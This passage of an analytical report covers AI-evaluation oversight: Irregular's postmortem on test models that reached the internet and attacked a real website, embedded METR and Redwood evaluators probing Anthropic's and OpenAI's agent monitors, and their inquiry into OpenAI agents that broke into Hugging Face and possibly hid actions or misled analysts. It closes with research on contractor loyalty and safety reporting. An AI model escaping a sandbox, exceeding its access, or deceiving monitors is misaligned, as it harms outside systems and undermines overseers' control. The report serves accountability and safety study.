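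Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also saw a contradiction between Irregular's reference to a single issue and its remark that internet access was related to many incidents at multiple organisations. This is less convincing, because Irregular may have meant that summer's incidents more widely, including those outside its own tests. He also complained, fairly, about missing dates. Irregular gave no total, named nobody responsible for the repairs, and gave outsiders no way to check them.

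Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec found it confusing that Irregular presented monitoring as difficult, since monitoring models was essentially its job. Irregular said that a model taking a hacking test looks suspicious all the time, so ordinary security software also flags its legitimate moves. That makes the logs hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect checking whether the machine is online.

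The Record contrasts the postmortem with a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose tests also led to unsanctioned activity by models that summer. The institute gave the number of incidents, the models and the times of detection. But it was slower than Irregular to tell a client, detecting the activity on 28 July and telling OpenAI on 3 August. The Record is too harsh on one point, since the postmortem does state that the affected parties had been notified, although it gives no dates.

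Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about the postmortem. Its fullest reply so far came on 3 November, when Lahav told a London conference that human error and time pressure were to blame, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said the firm had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the runs, since they stretched from January to at least May.

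Irregular had promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely but gave no date, and it does not appear to have published one by early November. In August, Lahav published an 11,000-word essay on the future of AI security, but Bloomberg notes that it left out the technical details of what had gone wrong.

Irregular does not seem to have lost its main clients over the incidents, although its own set-up was at fault. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in August that they would continue to work with the firm, and Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Sama, by contrast, lost its contract with Meta after the report on the smart glasses, which it had not designed. Irregular's skills are rarer than an annotation firm's, and its clients had less reason to feel betrayed because they controlled when and how the story came out.

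### Confidentiality between competing clients

Each developer could examine only its own runs, so only Irregular could see the pattern across developers. Anthropic knew that Claude had reached the internet, but could not check whether a rival's model had done the same in the same environment.

None of Irregular's contracts with the four developers is public. But a developer that shares an unreleased model will almost certainly require the vendor to keep the model's abilities, test results and existence confidential, especially from other developers. The vendor also has a commercial reason to stay quiet, because it would soon lose its clients if it talked freely about one client's failed test.

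This need not prevent a private warning. Irregular could tell Google that the environment for its tests in May had an open connection and list the runs that had used it without mentioning Anthropic. It could also say that other clients had the same problem. OpenAI wrote that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other labs.

A public answer is harder to give, because the industry is so small that even the number of affected clients can identify one of them. Irregular's work with Google DeepMind was already public. If the spokesperson had said on 7 August that four clients were affected, reporters would have quickly asked Google whether it was one of them. Irregular therefore had a legitimate reason to refuse, although it cited only its continuing investigation.

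Irregular also had an interest in a low number of incidents, which made the firm look better, so an outsider could not tell whether it was protecting Google or itself. A vendor could avoid this suspicion by agreeing in advance with all its clients that it will publish the number affected after, say, 30 days, even if some of them are not ready to come forward.

Shared environments also affect how hard a vendor looks for faults. If Irregular builds a separate environment for each client and finds a mistake in one, it has to admit the mistake to only one client. A mistake in an environment that four developers use puts all four contracts at risk, so the vendor has more reason not to investigate a doubtful result. But a shared vendor can also pass warnings between rivals that would not normally show each other their records. Without Irregular, OpenAI would have learned nothing about its own models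 from Anthropic's review, at least until Anthropic published.

### A right to ask about old tests

A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication, proposes contract terms to deal with this. The main one would let a client ask, months after a test, whether a fault the vendor has since discovered affected the client's runs. The vendor would have to answer without disclosing other customers' confidential information.

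To make that possible, the vendor keeps a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment, the network access in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether other customers shared the set-up. The vendor must also warn a client about any serious defect in an environment the client's runs used, even if it was found in someone else's test. According to the commentary, most contracts require a warning only if the test exposed the client's data or passwords or led to an unauthorised action.

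The proposed terms would have required Irregular to warn Google as soon as it knew that Gemini's tests had used the open environment, whereas a usual contract would have required a warning only once it knew that Gemini had done something unauthorised. On 27 July, under the proposed terms, Irregular would have looked up the faulty version, listed every run that had used it, and sent each client its part of the list.

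A list from Irregular might also have led Anthropic to the January run within days. Anthropic found the incident only in August, and its wider search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts, of which it picked out 9.2 million for closer examination, according to The Next Web. Few companies could afford a search on that scale, and the commentary focuses particularly on smaller customers.

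Irregular, however, believed that the environment was closed. If it had copied the network access for each run from the intended settings, it would have recorded "no internet access" for every faulty run, and the list would have been empty. The record is useful only if the vendor tests the connection at the start of each run and writes down the result. A vendor that did this would probably have caught the fault in January and not needed the list.

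The right would be more useful for mistakes that nobody thought to test for, such as the matching company name. Once Irregular knew that the name belonged to a real website, it could search the old target lists for that name and find every run that might have attacked the site.

The proposed terms also benefit only the parties to the contract. A company whose website a model had broken into would have no right to ask Irregular anything. Google apparently had its answer in late July without a contractual right to one, and was still free to wait until September to tell the public.

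None of the four developers has announced adopting these terms. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet conditions before they run its unreleased models without safeguards, and OpenAI promised in August to establish clearer procedures for notification and escalation. Those conditions or procedures could include a right to ask about old tests.

### What is known about Irregular's staff

No published account identifies an employee of Irregular who noticed the connection, raised a doubt about it or suffered for doing so. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the postmortem is unsigned. It mentions an engineering team that chose the fictional company name, but not who checked the name or who learned of the problem first. In August, an unnamed source, who may or may not have worked at Irregular, told Semafor that the company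 had cut off internet access for all the models it tested. If the staff signed NDAs, that could be one reason none of them has spoken publicly.

Somebody may have seen the connection and thought nothing of it. An earlier example imagined a tester who finds that a supposedly closed environment is online. At Irregular she might have had good reason not to worry, because the firm believes that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. She would recognise the connection as a fault only if she also knew what Irregular had promised this client. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular plans to document each set-up more clearly with its clients, and a tester who had that document could check the connection against it.

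Without it, she would have to ask someone, and Irregular typically had only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Lahav has not explained what the time pressure led his staff to skip. In a firm of 35 people, she can probably speak to a founder the same day, but she could hardly report anonymously.

Irregular says it is setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security and containment. If the team accepts reports from colleagues as well as running its own checks, it could be the obvious place for them to raise doubts.

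On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that does not become an incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An open connection that no model has yet used would plausibly qualify, so the tester could report it as a near-miss before anyone came to harm.

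The agencies recommend that organisations set up channels for receiving reports, and ask them to share near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the National Security Agency. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want organisations to publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate. Because the practices are voluntary, a vendor in Irregular's position could still take the tester's report, fix the connection and tell nobody outside the firm.

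## METR and Redwood Research inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

Irregular tested its clients' models in environments it had built. In the same year, Anthropic and OpenAI each let a few outside evaluators into its offices to examine its internal systems. These embedded evaluators came from the nonprofit METR, and at OpenAI also from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They could question the developer's engineers face to face, whereas Appen's raters had only a comment box. But they were there by invitation, and OpenAI could cut parts of what they wrote.

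### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the software that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents for harmful behaviour. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems, and its staff answered his questions throughout. He found several new vulnerabilities, but METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

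METR does not accept payment for this kind of work, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models.

Rein wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted copy. If an evaluator in his position is unsure how serious a finding is, he can presumably discuss it in full with the developer, but not with most of his own colleagues.

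METR published a short post about the exercise on 26 March. In May it quoted Rein's findings at length in a wider report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that none of the four companies had to approve that report. However, the report leaves out some supporting context and does not mark every omission.

Anthropic fixed some of the vulnerabilities, one of them within 24 hours. METR does not mention a formal procedure for escalating a finding in its public account. If Anthropic had refused to fix a serious fault, Rein would apparently have had no agreed person to take it to next.

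### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood to study how the agents behaved. METR had just published its view of what such investigations should cover. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" were behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

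The agreed scope at OpenAI was narrower. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answered seven set questions, such as whether the agents had worked together and whether they had hidden their actions. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned remedies.

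The evaluators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They began on 29 July with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. The transcripts recorded what individual agents did and how they reasoned. In their first private report, the evaluators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 August to clear these up. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again on 15 August and gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts.

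The evaluators twice told OpenAI that their evidence had gaps, and both times OpenAI responded within ten days. Labenz, the volunteer red-teamer, had resubmitted his phishing prompt for about a year without learning why it still worked. OpenAI probably had more reason to satisfy the evaluators than Labenz because they were about to publish a report on a famous incident.

The evaluators could not query the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said that it had also removed its own researchers' access to the model. The evaluators had to ask for datasets because they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

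METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit the evaluators valued at about $400,000. They used the models to run AI agents that did much of the analysis, because the transcripts were far too long for them to read. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the evaluators could not rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

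OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the evaluators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public one to 30. The evaluators stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after reading OpenAI's comments.

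The report came out on 26 August. OpenAI published its own 38-page account the same day, including steps to prevent a repeat, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI drew partly on the evaluators' work, but the evaluators did not see its account in advance or check its claims, so their involvement is not evidence that OpenAI's remedies work.

### A second exercise at OpenAI

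METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to test the software that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The test ran from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building.

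METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and they could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

These terms were stricter than the ones for the Hugging Face report, though the developer and both nonprofits were the same. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

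### Where an evaluator can take a concern

In a paper led by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Charnock and colleagues propose terms for making such visits regular. They know the evaluators' side well, and they thank Rein and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation firm Apollo Research, for comments.

They suggest escalating concerns in three steps. Evaluators would first give their findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that also failed, a government body would receive a largely unredacted report, perhaps only in cases such as a potential breach of the law or an imminent safety threat.

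Charnock and colleagues want developers to adopt the first two steps now. They leave the government step for later because developers that are free to refuse an assessment may do so if evaluators can report them to the authorities.

The first step would have given Labenz the contact he lacked at OpenAI in 2022.

However, the paper does not specify how serious a concern must be to be escalated. A developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about this in the cases where the procedure matters most. The senior employee may also have reasons to play down an expensive finding. An evaluator who has already left may not learn until the next visit whether the developer fixed the fault, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessments to short visits.

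### Redaction and retaliation

Under the same proposals, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would see it first and have a limited time to correct mistakes and request cuts. It could protect sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any cut affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its plans for each recommendation and explain any rejections.

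OpenAI's rights in August were much broader, since it could cut any non-public information, sensitive or not. The evaluators' statement at the top of the report suggests that OpenAI did not secretly remove anything vital, but that depended on how it chose to use those rights.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication altogether. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but if the company used it, the public could learn little more than that an assessment had happened. They conclude that developers should not be able to block findings.

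Individual evaluators would be free to report serious safety risks or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own organisation. They need protection from their own organisation because an evaluation firm that hopes to be invited back has a motive to keep employees quiet. The contract would preserve evaluators' existing legal whistleblowing rights, make exceptions to the NDA, and commit the developer not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to define which matters this protection should cover.

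### The chief executives' promises

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised a review team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. He also proposed limits on redaction similar to those in the GovAI-led paper. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI.

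The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has endorsed such assessments on certain minimum conditions. According to Charnock and colleagues, these require evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result. METR's work at OpenAI that summer seems to have met the conditions about money, but OpenAI's broad power to cut the text is hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

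Anthropic has since begun what looks like a continuing arrangement. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and with Accenture, one of the vendors whose workers had rated Bard. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they assess. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*, but it had been reviewing such reports since 2025, before it had this access.

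OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

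The programme is less than Altman promised, as Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes it and the choice of assessors. Apollo will be inside OpenAI for four months, not indefinitely. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

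The rule about staff affects employees with safety concerns. Charnock and colleagues expect that people inside a developer may tell an embedded evaluator things they have not raised with management. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who is afraid of her manager would probably not contact Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

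OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and ask the company for statements about things the assessors have learned informally.

### Dependence on the next invitation

An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to return has a reason to write a gentler report. METR's main problem is access to material such as OpenAI's transcripts, which no donor can provide. It takes no fees from developers, and by August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its free use of OpenAI's models was worth less than 1 per cent of that.

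Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

That admission deserves a lot of weight because it comes from the people who made the choices, but it does not show that they hid anything important. They reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and they listed the limits of their evidence at length. If they softened the report, they more likely did so through emphasis and tone, which are hard to check without the private version.

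Some proposed safeguards deal with other pressures. A ban on payments tied to findings removes a financial motive, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join the developer makes a future job offer less tempting. Giving evaluators editorial control limits what the developer can cut, but evaluators can still choose to leave things out.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest that people who are not embedded should periodically review the findings, which could catch an evaluator who has grown too friendly with the staff. This would have worked poorly in March, because even the METR colleagues who received Rein's report had a redacted copy. The reviewers would also belong to the same organisation as the evaluator and want the same access.

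A long contract with access rights fixed in advance better protects evaluators' independence, because they do not have to be invited back after every critical report. Anthropic's arrangement may offer this protection, depending on how easily Anthropic can end the contract. A four-month term like Apollo's offers less. Hiring several evaluators could expose a lenient one, but it also lets the developer renew only the agreements it found comfortable.

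Inspectors in other industries have firmer protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the operator cannot send them away for writing a harsh report. Illinois law requires large AI developers to hire a third party for an annual audit. Developers therefore cannot skip the audit, but an auditor they select may still want to be selected again. None of the voluntary safeguards fully removes this motive.

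### Terms that could cover vendor staff

Several of these terms would also help an ordinary rater or red-teamer. Others work only because the evaluators have technical skills and a public reputation that the developer wants.

| Term for embedded evaluators | Could it cover vendor staff? |
|---|---|
| A named senior employee at the developer who must deal with concerns | Yes, if other staff sort the reports first |
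| Escalation to the board or an oversight body | Partly, for a serious concern that the senior employee has left unresolved |
| Protection from retaliation by both the developer and the worker's own employer | Yes |
| NDA exceptions and a promise not to sue over good-faith reports | Yes |
| Reasons for rejecting a recommendation | Yes, as a short reply to the worker |
| Employee-like access to systems, staff and documents | No. It would be costly and risky to give it to thousands of people |
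| Editorial control over a published report | No. Vendor staff are not hired to publish one |

The main practical difficulty is the number of workers. OpenAI could answer three evaluators in person, but a large developer may rely on thousands of raters. A senior safety manager cannot read every low score, but she could read the few reports that a worker marks as urgent and a trained colleague finds credible, such as Ana's warning about warfarin and ibuprofen.

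Evaluators can also put pressure on a developer by complaining publicly when it denies them access. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about the Hugging Face incident. Stackhouse, the Appen rater, lost his job for about three weeks after writing to the Senate. A rater without METR's standing needs protection from retaliation more than METR's staff do.

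A promise not to retaliate has to bind both the vendor and its client to be of much use. If only Appen made the promise, Google could still ask it to remove a rater, and if only Google did, Appen could still dismiss one. Even a promise by both companies might not have saved the jobs at Sama, because Meta ended a whole contract and did not single out anyone who had talked to the press. To cover that case, a client would have to agree not to cancel a contract because of a safety report, and the vendor would have to prove why the client had cancelled it.

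A direct reporting line to the developer could also weaken Google's argument that it does not employ its vendors' raters. Google could reduce that risk by limiting the line to safety concerns and leaving pay, hours and discipline to the vendor. METR's staff do not raise the same problem, since METR clearly employs them and Anthropic has announced that they work inside Anthropic.

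## Loyalty to the vendor and to the client: studies of contract workers

METR's staff work for another organisation when they visit a developer, and nobody expects them to be loyal to the developer. A rater's position is less clear, since she may spend years improving one company's product while another company pays her. Researchers call a worker's separate attachments to the two companies "dual commitment", and have studied it since the late 1990s among temps, computing contractors and outsourced public-service staff. Their findings help predict whom a contracted worker will tell about a safety concern that her vendor would rather keep from the client.

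### How researchers measure attachment

Commitment is whatever ties a person to an organisation. *Defining and Creating Employee Commitment*, from the Institute for Employment Studies, summarises the best-known model, which Allen and Meyer published in 1990 and which has three parts. Affective commitment is emotional, as when a rater stays because she likes the place. Continuance commitment comes from what she would lose by leaving, such as her wages when she has no other job in sight. Normative commitment is a sense of obligation, perhaps to a manager who gave her a chance.

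Research on contract workers mostly deals with affective commitment. A typical questionnaire asks people how much they agree, for example, that they feel emotionally attached to the organisation or that its problems feel like their own. Researchers average the answers into a score. To measure dual commitment, they ask the same questions twice, once about the employer and once about the client.

A related idea is identification, which Li, Jia and colleagues (2023) define in *Identity Predicament and Identity Defense* as the extent to which people define themselves through an organisation. Researchers measure it by asking, for example, whether someone says "we" when she talks about the company, or takes criticism of it personally. A rater can be fond of a vendor that pays her on time without seeing herself as part of it. The distinction matters because the two measures seem to relate differently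 to speaking up.

### What ties workers to each company

In *The dual commitments of contingent workers* (2003), Liden, Wayne and colleagues predicted that workers who see a company's procedures as fair will feel supported by it, and that feeling supported will make them more committed to it. They expected this to happen separately at the agency, which corresponds to the vendor here, and at the client. They surveyed 98 contingent workers and asked each one's manager at the client to rate how much the worker helped others. The results supported all their hypotheses, including that workers who were more committed to the client would be more helpful there.

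Having managers rate helpfulness strengthens the study, because the link between commitment and helpfulness can't then be explained by some workers answering every question favourably. But the sample is only 98 people. At that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.2 to pass the usual test of significance, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the differences between people. The hypotheses can therefore be right even if other factors explain most of the differences in workers' commitment. Helping colleagues is also very different from telling a client that its instructions are dangerous.

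Support from the client matters in other kinds of outsourced work too. Coyle-Shapiro and Morrow (2006), in *Organizational and client commitment among contracted employees*, surveyed long-term employees of four British contractors that delivered a service for a government body. Employees who felt supported by the client, or found it an attractive organisation, were more committed to it. Connelly, Gallagher and Gilley (2007) repeated the study with temporary workers and again found that those who felt supported by the client were more committed to it.

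Contract workers seem to become attached to the vendor and the client for partly different reasons. *The Effects of Variable Work Arrangements on the Organizational Commitment* surveyed 197 contingent workers and found that those who were satisfied with their pay and felt supported by the agency were more committed to it. Workers were more committed to the client when they felt supported by it, got on well with their co-workers and were satisfied with the job itself.

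George and Chattopadhyay (2005), in *One foot in each camp*, found a similar division among contract workers in information technology. How these workers saw an organisation's character was more closely related to identification with their employer, while their social relations at work were more closely related to identification with the client.

These results suggest that many raters will have only a weak attachment to the developer. Bard's raters had no direct contact with Google about their work, so they had no relationships with its staff to build on. Sama's annotators worked all night in Meta's software, but using a client's software builds less attachment than working with its staff. Labenz, by contrast, dealt with OpenAI's staff for two months. Platform workers who never learn the client's name can hardly become attached to it, although they may care about the product.

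*Second-class citizen?* surveyed 623 contract workers and found that their commitment to both their employer and the client varied with whether they felt their status at the client resembled that of its regular employees. Both commitments affected whether they intended to quit their employer. A developer that keeps its distance from raters for legal reasons could therefore also affect how they feel about the vendor.

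The type of contract may also change the balance between loyalty to the vendor and loyalty to the client. Giunchi, Chambel and Ghislieri propose that agency workers' attachments depend on whether their agency contract is permanent or temporary. A permanent contract probably strengthens the tie to the agency, since it lasts longer than any one assignment. By the same reasoning, Sama's reported move from annual contracts to one- or two-month contracts would have given annotators less reason to feel attached to Sama.

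On average, agency workers identify less with the organisation than permanent staff do, but the gap is smaller for a minority with more autonomy and better compensation, according to *Work Motivation and Reactions to Injustice of Temporary Workers*. That minority may include a doctor who grades medical answers for a few well-paid hours a week, but probably not someone who rates answers against a timer because she can find no other work.

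### Whether the two attachments compete

Most of the evidence suggests that workers who are more loyal to the client also tend to be more loyal to the vendor. Coyle-Shapiro and Morrow found that employees' commitment to the contractor helped explain their commitment to the client, even after accounting for the client's support and attractiveness. Connelly and colleagues found that support from the client was also related to commitment to the agency. Among 8,283 agency workers in Italy, attachments to the agency and the client were related to each other and grew with the support that workers received from each.

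Workers who feel attached to the client may also feel attached to their agency because a good assignment reflects well on the agency that arranged it. Alternatively, the two attachments may only appear to rise together because some people answer every question about their work positively. It is hard to distinguish these explanations with a single survey. George and Chattopadhyay also report that workers were more likely to identify with both organisations when they saw the two as similar. A small evaluation firm full of AI researchers probably resembles an AI developer more than a large outsourcing company does, so its staff may find it easier to identify with both their employer and the developer.

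Contract workers' attachment to the agency does not always match their attachment to the client. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 Chinese workers whose agencies had sent them to work at other companies, and scored how strongly each person identified with the agency and with the client. An engineering project manager scored high on both, an equipment operator scored high on the agency and low on the client, and a product inspector scored low on both. "Low" means below the average for the 34 workers, so these scores can't be compared with those from other studies.

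Li and colleagues argue that workers look to the agency for security and stability and to the host company for self-worth and growth, so neither can make up for what the other fails to provide. The problems they describe arise when workers' experience of either company doesn't match what they expected. For example, a vendor might pay a rater well enough while the client gives her no sign that her judgement counts.

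Clients and employers may also compete for workers' commitment, a possibility that van Rossenberg, Swart and colleagues (2022) examine in *Commitment Systems in Cross-boundary Work*. This is compatible with the surveys, which show that people who like one company tend to like the other, but not what they do when the two companies want different things. A rater who likes both still has to choose if her vendor wants her to keep quiet about something the client ought to know.

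### From attachment to speaking up

The largest relevant body of evidence concerns whistleblowing in ordinary organisations. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. It found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people intended to report than to whether they had reported. An attitude such as loyalty is therefore likely to predict what a rater would write in a survey better than what she would do about a dangerous instruction.

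Some of this gap is easy to understand. People risk nothing by saying they would report a concern, and those who feel committed to their company may also like to think of themselves as people who would speak up. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) points out that researchers have warned about hypothetical answers for decades but have done little to test the warning. Studies of intention shouldn't be dismissed, but evidence of actual reports deserves more weight.

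Studies of actual reports are also limited because researchers usually reach people after they have reported, when the company may have ignored or punished them. If a rater warns her vendor, loses shifts and then scores low on commitment in a survey, the low score is a result of her report. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that disloyal people are the ones who speak up.

The same meta-analysis found that people who were closer to a wrongdoer had a stronger intention to report, which is surprising because one might expect them to protect someone they knew. "Closer" may mean that they were friends, or that they worked near the wrongdoer in the organisation and so understood better what was going on. If the finding applies to AI work, raters may be less inclined to report, because they have usually never met the person at the developer who wrote their instructions.

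Reporting wrongdoing is only one kind of voice, since a rater may question an instruction without thinking that anyone has done anything wrong. The distinction between commitment and identification is useful for understanding voice in this broader sense. *Voices of Loyal Members* cites earlier work that found no relationship between voice and loyalty measured as affective commitment, and argues that identification is more likely to predict voice. Affective commitment lasts only as long as a worker's good feelings, which a quarrel with a manager can end.

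The argument draws on the normative conflict model, which the psychologist Dominic Packer proposed in 2008. In this model, people who identify strongly with a group will challenge one of its rules if they believe the rule harms the group. People who identify weakly with it are more inclined to disengage, because they do not see its mistakes as their problem. However, the model applies to one group at a time, so it does not explain what happens when the same warning would help the client and hurt the vendor.

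Research on agency workers' voice is at an earlier stage. *Workers' voice from the triangular employment relationship lens*, by Oyetunde, Prouska and McKearney, sets out a framework with four levels of forces that affect whether these workers speak up, but does not test it on data. In later fieldwork among British agency and platform workers, researchers described managers who deliberately silenced them. Some of the same forces affected both groups, but the differences between the groups were large, and the agency's relationship with its client was one of the factors that mattered. In another study, older temporary workers in France moved over time from voice and loyalty towards cynicism, neglect and leaving.

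No published study appears to have measured annotators' or red-teamers' loyalty to the vendor and the client and then recorded whether they reported a safety concern. Any claim about how loyalty affects their reporting is an inference from studies of people in other jobs.

### Four predictions about an unsafe instruction

Suppose Ana, the rater from the earlier examples, knows who the client is this time. The client tells raters on her project to stop marking answers down for leaving out drug warnings, because users find the warnings tiresome. Ana remembers the man on warfarin and thinks the instruction is unsafe. Her vendor's contract is up for renewal next month, the client provides a third of the vendor's revenue, and managers have asked everyone to avoid friction.

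The following are predictions, not findings. They assume that Ana tries to spare a company she is attached to and that her concern is equally strong in every row.

| Attachment to the vendor | Attachment to the client | Ana's predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Asks her team lead to raise the instruction with the client, and wants to know the answer |
| Strong | Weak | Tells her team lead, and lets the matter drop if the vendor wants it dropped |
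| Weak | Strong | Writes to the client's staff directly, if she has a way to reach them |
| Weak | Weak | Follows the instruction or leaves the project; if she does report it, she is the most likely of the four to go outside both companies |

If Ana is attached to both companies, she has reason both to speak and to be careful. A chatbot that harms someone would damage the client and, in time, the vendor that helped train it. She will probably raise her concern as a question, such as whether the instruction was meant to cover blood thinners. Asking politely lets the client correct a mistake without embarrassment and lets the vendor look conscientious a month before the renewal, but it also makes it easy for the client to say no.

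The prediction for workers strongly attached only to the vendor depends heavily on whom the instruction endangers. Here the instruction endangers the client's users, while a complaint endangers the vendor, so loyalty to the vendor gives these workers a reason to keep the matter in-house. If the instruction exposed the vendor to prosecution, as OpenAI's image request did at Sama, the same loyalty would give them a reason to speak up loudly.

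If Ana is strongly attached only to the client, the vendor's fears should matter little to her. Her obstacle is the lack of a reporting route. If she has only a comment box, she must ask her team lead for a contact at the client, which reveals her plan. Strong attachment to the client alone is probably rare among raters and more common among experts who have worked alongside a developer's staff. Labenz may be an example, although he had no vendor.

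Workers who are weakly attached to both the vendor and the client can respond to a safety concern in the widest range of ways. Most will see little point in spending unpaid time on a warning, and a platform worker can take another project instead. But a worker who cares about the users for some other reason has no loyalty to either company to hold her back. She would lose less by going to a regulator or a reporter than someone who is friends with the vendor's managers. So this group might make the fewest reports overall and still make a large share of the public ones.

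The behaviour of people in earlier cases is not evidence of their loyalties, so we cannot use it to sort them into these rows. Stackhouse had rated Google's results for about ten years before he wrote to the Senate. That might reflect deep attachment to the product or no attachment to either company, and nobody asked him questions that would distinguish the two. Inferring attachment from the act of reporting would guarantee that the predictions come true, so the cases could not test them.

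### When loyalty keeps people quiet

Attachment can also stop a concern from forming, although its role in the predictions is fairly benign. The more a rater trusts the client or the vendor, the less need she sees to check. If she trusts the client, she may assume that its doctors approved the instruction, and she may be right. If she trusts the vendor, she may accept a manager's assurance that someone has passed the question on.

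Loyal people can also silence others. The red-teamer who told OpenAI's staff about Labenz's conversations seems to have believed that secrecy would make AI safer. A rater who wants her vendor to survive could put similar pressure on Ana, and might do it more effectively than a manager, because three dozen colleagues may lose work if the client takes offence.

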